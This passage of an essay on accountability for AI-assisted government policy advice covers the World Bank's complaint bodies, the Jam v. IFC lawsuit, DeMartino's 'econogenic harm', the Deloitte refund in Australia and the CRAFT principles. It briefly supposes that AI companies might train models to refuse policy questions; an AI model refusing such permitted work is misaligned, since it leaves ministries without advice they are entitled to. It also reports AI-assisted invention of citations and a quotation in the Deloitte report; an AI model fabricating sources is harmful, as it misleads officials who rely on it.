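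After an investigation, the Bank's managers draw up a plan to put things right, and carrying it out can take years. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) lists a complaint about a coastal project in Togo that the Panel registered in September 2021. The Bank was still carrying out its plan in March 2026. Bank Information Center, a campaign group, complains of the Bank's "persistent inability to deliver remedy" in its opinion piece *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*.

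In June 2026 the Bank's boards decided to merge the Panel with two other complaints bodies, which will keep working in the meantime (World Bank, 2026). Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) reports that campaigners doubt the new body will be independent enough.

### A lawsuit over a power plant

Courts have offered even less. In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, lent $450 million to a company building a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The company did not follow the required plan to protect the surrounding area, and the IFC's own auditors criticised its supervision of the project. In 2015 local farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington, saying the plant had polluted their land and water.

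The IFC replied that it was immune. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete at the time, but people can now sue foreign governments in American courts over some commercial activities. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that today's narrower immunity applies. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought Congress had wanted to protect these organisations' work, much of which could count as commercial.

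The villagers won that argument but later lost the case. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, held that the core of their complaint was the running of the plant in India, not the lending decisions in Washington. The court relied on an earlier case in which a traveller bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. American courts could not hear that case either, because selling the pass had harmed nobody. The Supreme Court turned down the villagers' second request for review in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

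By the same reasoning, a lawsuit by Mozambique's cashew workers over advice written in Washington would probably have failed, because the factories closed in Mozambique. The IMF is even harder to sue, since its charter protects it from every kind of lawsuit unless it agrees to be sued. According to Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026), a statement by campaign groups, people who ask why the World Bank has immunity are told that it has the Inspection Panel, which hears complaints. If so, weakening the panel would also weaken the case for immunity.

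An AI company has no immunity of this kind. But someone suing it over a failed policy would still have to show that the advice caused the loss, even though a government read the advice and made its own decision.

### DeMartino and the harm economists cause

Doctors call harm caused by medical treatment "iatrogenic". DeMartino (2014), in *Econogenic harm, economists, and the tragedy of economics*, proposed "econogenic" for harm that economists cause. He pointed out that economics has no equivalent of medical malpractice, so economists are not legally liable for their mistakes, however severe. He rejected the rule "first, do no harm" for economists because nearly every economic policy hurts someone, so an economist who followed it could recommend almost nothing.

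The main target of DeMartino's *Professional Economic Ethics* (2012) was a rule for choosing policies that he called "maxi-max", which picks the option with the best possible result and ignores what happens if it fails. Suppose a fast reform would raise incomes by 20% if it worked and cut them by 30% if it failed, while a slow one would raise them by 8% or cut them by 2%. Maxi-max selects the fast reform even if it has a 90% chance of failing. DeMartino argued that leading economists had used this rule, without saying so, when they urged free-market reforms on poor and post-communist countries. Wells's review of the book quotes Jeffrey Sachs's 1991 advice to work out how much society can take and then "move three times quicker than that".

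This criticism is unfair to Russia's advisers in one respect, because they had considered the risk of moving slowly and thought it was worse than the risk of moving fast. DeMartino is more persuasive about consent. A doctor explains the risks of an operation and asks the patient to agree, but Russians heard a promise that the economy would be stable within a year.

DeMartino wanted economists to study their own mistakes, spend time with the people their policies affect and warn the public how little they know. He did not call for licences or a binding code because he feared mainstream economists would use them to exclude dissenters. Duckworth, in *Responsible Economists*, argued that DeMartino's case needs revising and that economists have a personal responsibility to stay open to rival schools of thought. Both proposals rely on advisers' consciences, and neither would compensate victims.

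Informed consent would be a useful standard for governments that use AI. Before acting on AI advice, a ministry could publish the forecast, its range of uncertainty and who is likely to lose from the plan, so that people can object while the plan can still change.

### Who controls what

At least four parties may contribute to a decision that a government makes with AI:

| | What they control | What they can be asked to prove | What they can be made to pay |
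|---|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Training, testing and when a version is withdrawn | Which version gave the answer, and what faults its tests had found | Usually little, because software contracts commonly cap damages |
| **Vendor or consultant** | The choice of model, its instructions and the documents it can search | That it disclosed its use of AI and checked the sources | Part or all of the fee, and damages up to any cap |
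| **Official** | The question, the facts supplied and the checks on the answer | What they asked, what they checked and who disagreed | A job or promotion, but rarely money |
| **Minister** | The decision | What advice they saw and why they followed it | Their office, while taxpayers fund any compensation |

Suppose an AI adviser overestimates the revenue from a new fuel tax. If the official who asked for the estimate knew that smugglers supply half the country's fuel and didn't mention it, the official should answer for the omission. If a consultant linked the model to an outdated tax law, the consultant should answer for that error. If the model makes the same mistake for 20 finance ministries, only the developer can correct it for all of them. And if the minister read a warning about smuggling and ignored it, the minister should answer to voters.

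These answers are based on the norm that responsibility for a mistake should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar argument about accidents in 1970. Applying this norm to AI advice is an inference, and existing arrangements don't follow it well. Developers have the most control over a model's faults but usually bear little liability for them, while an official who has never seen the training data can lose their job over them.

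### What Deloitte paid back

An Australian case shows what a client can recover under a contract. In December 2024 the country's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August a journalist told the department that a welfare academic, whom Fortune (2025) identified as Chris Rudge of Sydney University, had found serious errors in it. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed did not exist and, according to Fortune, included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

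Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom of information law show that the department and Deloitte gave different accounts of the errors. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and told Australia's finance department that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte said the employment department knew the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but never attributed them to AI. She asked Deloitte to correct its account and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.

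Deloitte paid the refund, according to CFO Dive, which put the original value of the contract at about A$440,000. The refund was about 22% of that price. Rishniw had a strong claim to the refunded instalment because its payment depended on a final report that met professional standards. She did not have to prove that the errors had caused any loss, which would have been much harder.

The remedy worked quickly but had little to do with whether the advice was right. Deloitte corrected the references and stood by its findings, and the department kept the substance of the review. If those findings were wrong, a welfare recipient who lost payments as a result would get nothing from the refund. Deloitte also states in its letters that an approved professional scheme limits its liability, which might have capped a claim for larger losses.

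The UK government tells departments to use contracts to make suppliers open about their AI systems. Deloitte's case suggests that contracts should also require the supplier to disclose every use of AI, including for footnotes, and the client to hold back part of the fee until someone has opened each source. Opening the sources would cost little compared with Deloitte's A$440,000 fee.

South Africa later withdrew its AI policy. Officials had drafted it themselves, so the government had no contractor to ask for a refund, and nobody repaid the cost of the delay.

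### Rules that require a responsible person

Three months after that withdrawal, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha of Stellenbosch University in South Africa published *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), which proposes rules for policymakers. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The accountability principle requires a specific person to answer for each decision to which a model contributed, without passing that responsibility to the model.

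Fourie and colleagues add that accountability is possible only where control and rigour already exist. Control includes keeping the ability to do the work without the model, and rigour includes checking its output against original sources. An official who could do neither would be unable to explain why the advice was wrong.

Under CRAFT's transparency principle, disclosure should be fuller as AI moves from correcting the language to contributing to the substance. The South African officials who said they had used ChatGPT for "editing" would have had to say which of the two they meant. Fourie and colleagues disclosed that a model had written the first draft of their own summary table. But CRAFT is only a proposal, with no penalty for a ministry that ignores it.

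Australia's policy has more force because it sets mandatory requirements for government agencies. The Australian Government's *Strategy and oversight* requires them to publish a statement on how they use AI, and assigns accountability both for the agency and for each use. *Preparedness and operations* adds the principle that officials must be able to "explain, justify and take ownership of advice and decisions" when they use AI. Including advice is important because many failures begin in a briefing, long before anyone makes a formal decision.

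Britain's Ministry of Justice (2025) requires a named person to be accountable for an AI model's performance, decisions and compliance, though its framework is for software engineers. Each part of the armed forces and defence ministry has nominated a senior officer responsible for AI, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

CRAFT requires a person to be responsible for each decision. Making someone responsible for a whole system is easier but less useful after a failure. The head of AI in a department of 5,000 people can explain why the department bought a chatbot, but probably not why one briefing in March recommended a tax.

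### A record written before the result

The simplest way to meet CRAFT's requirement is for an official to complete a short record before the minister decides. For example, an invented country wants to raise its export tax on raw nuts. In the first half of 2026, exporters declared $100 million of nuts and paid $18 million in tax.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Question asked** | "If we raise the tax from 18% to 22% on 1 January 2027, how much will it bring in by 30 June?" Full question and answer saved. |
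| **Model version** | Version 3.1, through the ministry's own system, with access to customs records for 2021–2026 |
| **Sources checked** | The answer cited six. Ana Duarte opened five but could not find the sixth, so she removed it and asked the question again. |
| **Forecast and date** | $19–21.5 million, with 80% confidence. Made on 3 November 2026, to be checked on 31 July 2027. |
| **Dissent** | The head of customs at the main port expects exporters to hide more of their cargo, and revenue of about $16 million. |
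| **Responsible official** | Ana Duarte, head of trade taxes, who had two weeks to check the advice and could reject it |
| **Result that triggers review** | Revenue below $18 million. The audit office, not Duarte's unit, carries out the review. |

The trigger is when the higher tax brings in less than the old one. That happens if declared exports fall by more than 18%, because 22% of $82 million is about $18 million. A poor harvest could have the same effect, so a shortfall should start a review rather than cancel the tax automatically. The auditors could compare the country's export figures with the imports recorded by buyers abroad. If the gap had grown, the head of customs was probably right.

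Saving the model's answer matters as much as saving the question. Fourie and colleagues note that a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The developer may also have withdrawn version 3.1 by July. Without the saved answer, nobody could tell whether the model or Duarte had left out the smuggling.

The norm that a named person should answer comes from CRAFT. The other norms are inferences from the older cases. The trigger is the kind of early warning sign that was missing in Greece, and an independent reviewer does not have to defend the original forecast. The line for dissent comes from Wayne Merry's experience in Moscow, where colleagues who disagreed with him could limit how many people read his warning. That line should include the dissenter's own estimate so that the review can also show when the dissenter was wrong.

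Publishing such records would let people outside the ministry find errors, as Rudge did in Australia, but it might discourage officials from writing down their doubts. A reasonable compromise is to publish the question, sources and forecast with the decision, and the names of dissenters later or only with their consent. A ministry should also say where people harmed by the policy can complain. Unlike the Inspection Panel, whoever hears the complaints should be able to consider whether the forecast was reasonable.

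A full record makes sense when AI advice could change a decision, but not when AI only corrects spelling. Keeping one for every use would waste time, and officials would start copying old entries.

### If ministers decide, should advisers answer at all?

One view is that an elected government is responsible for the advice it follows, because voters can remove a minister but not a consultant or an AI company. On this view, making advisers liable would let ministers blame them for unpopular choices. It might also encourage advisers to demand more control over policy, since they would be held liable for its failures.

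The argument is right about the choice itself. A minister who knows that a tax will probably close factories, and decides it is worth it, should not be able to hold a software company responsible for the closures. But ministers can answer only for what they could have known. Greek ministers could not see the multiplier in the IMF's forecast, and Australian ministers could not have learned from Deloitte's original report that AI had helped with the citations. The adviser should therefore answer for false sources, hidden assumptions and undisclosed conflicts of interest, while the minister answers for the decision.

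The argument is also weaker when a government would have lost badly needed loans by refusing the advice, as in Mozambique. An adviser with that much power over the decision should share responsibility for it.

### Would blame make advice timid?

An official who fears punishment may ask the AI adviser for a vague answer, or for a range so wide that it cannot be wrong. An AI company that fears lawsuits may train its models to refuse policy questions. Either would leave a small ministry worse off, especially one with no other source of advice.

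Ministries that punish wrong forecasts risk punishing good advisers. A well-calibrated adviser who gives ten independent forecasts with 80% ranges should expect two outcomes to fall outside them. The chance that all ten fall inside is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A ministry that punished every miss would therefore punish about nine in ten such advisers, and the rest would soon learn to give wider ranges.

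Ministries should instead judge forecasts over many records and reserve penalties for failures the official could have avoided, such as citing a study nobody opened. Duarte should be penalized if she deleted the customs chief's warning, but not just because revenue comes in at $17 million.

### The risk of a scapegoat

A named official can be a convenient person to blame. As far as is known, South Africa's communications department suspended only two officials over its draft AI policy. They may well have been careless, but nobody above them had checked the draft's references either.

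One response is to divide responsibility among several named people. The Australian Capital Territory Government's *Draft ACT AI Policy and Assurance Framework* requires four responsible officers for each eligible AI project, each with a separate role. This makes it harder to blame one person for everything. But unless each officer has a specific task that the others can see, it could also repeat South Africa's problem, where each office assumed that another had done the checking.

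The objection is strongest for a system that nobody in the ministry can check. An official who signs for its advice takes the blame without gaining any control, which Fourie and colleagues warn against. In that case, the person who approved the system for such advice should answer for the advice. An official who lacks the time or expertise to check an answer should be able to refuse to sign, and a manager who overrules the refusal should be named in the record.
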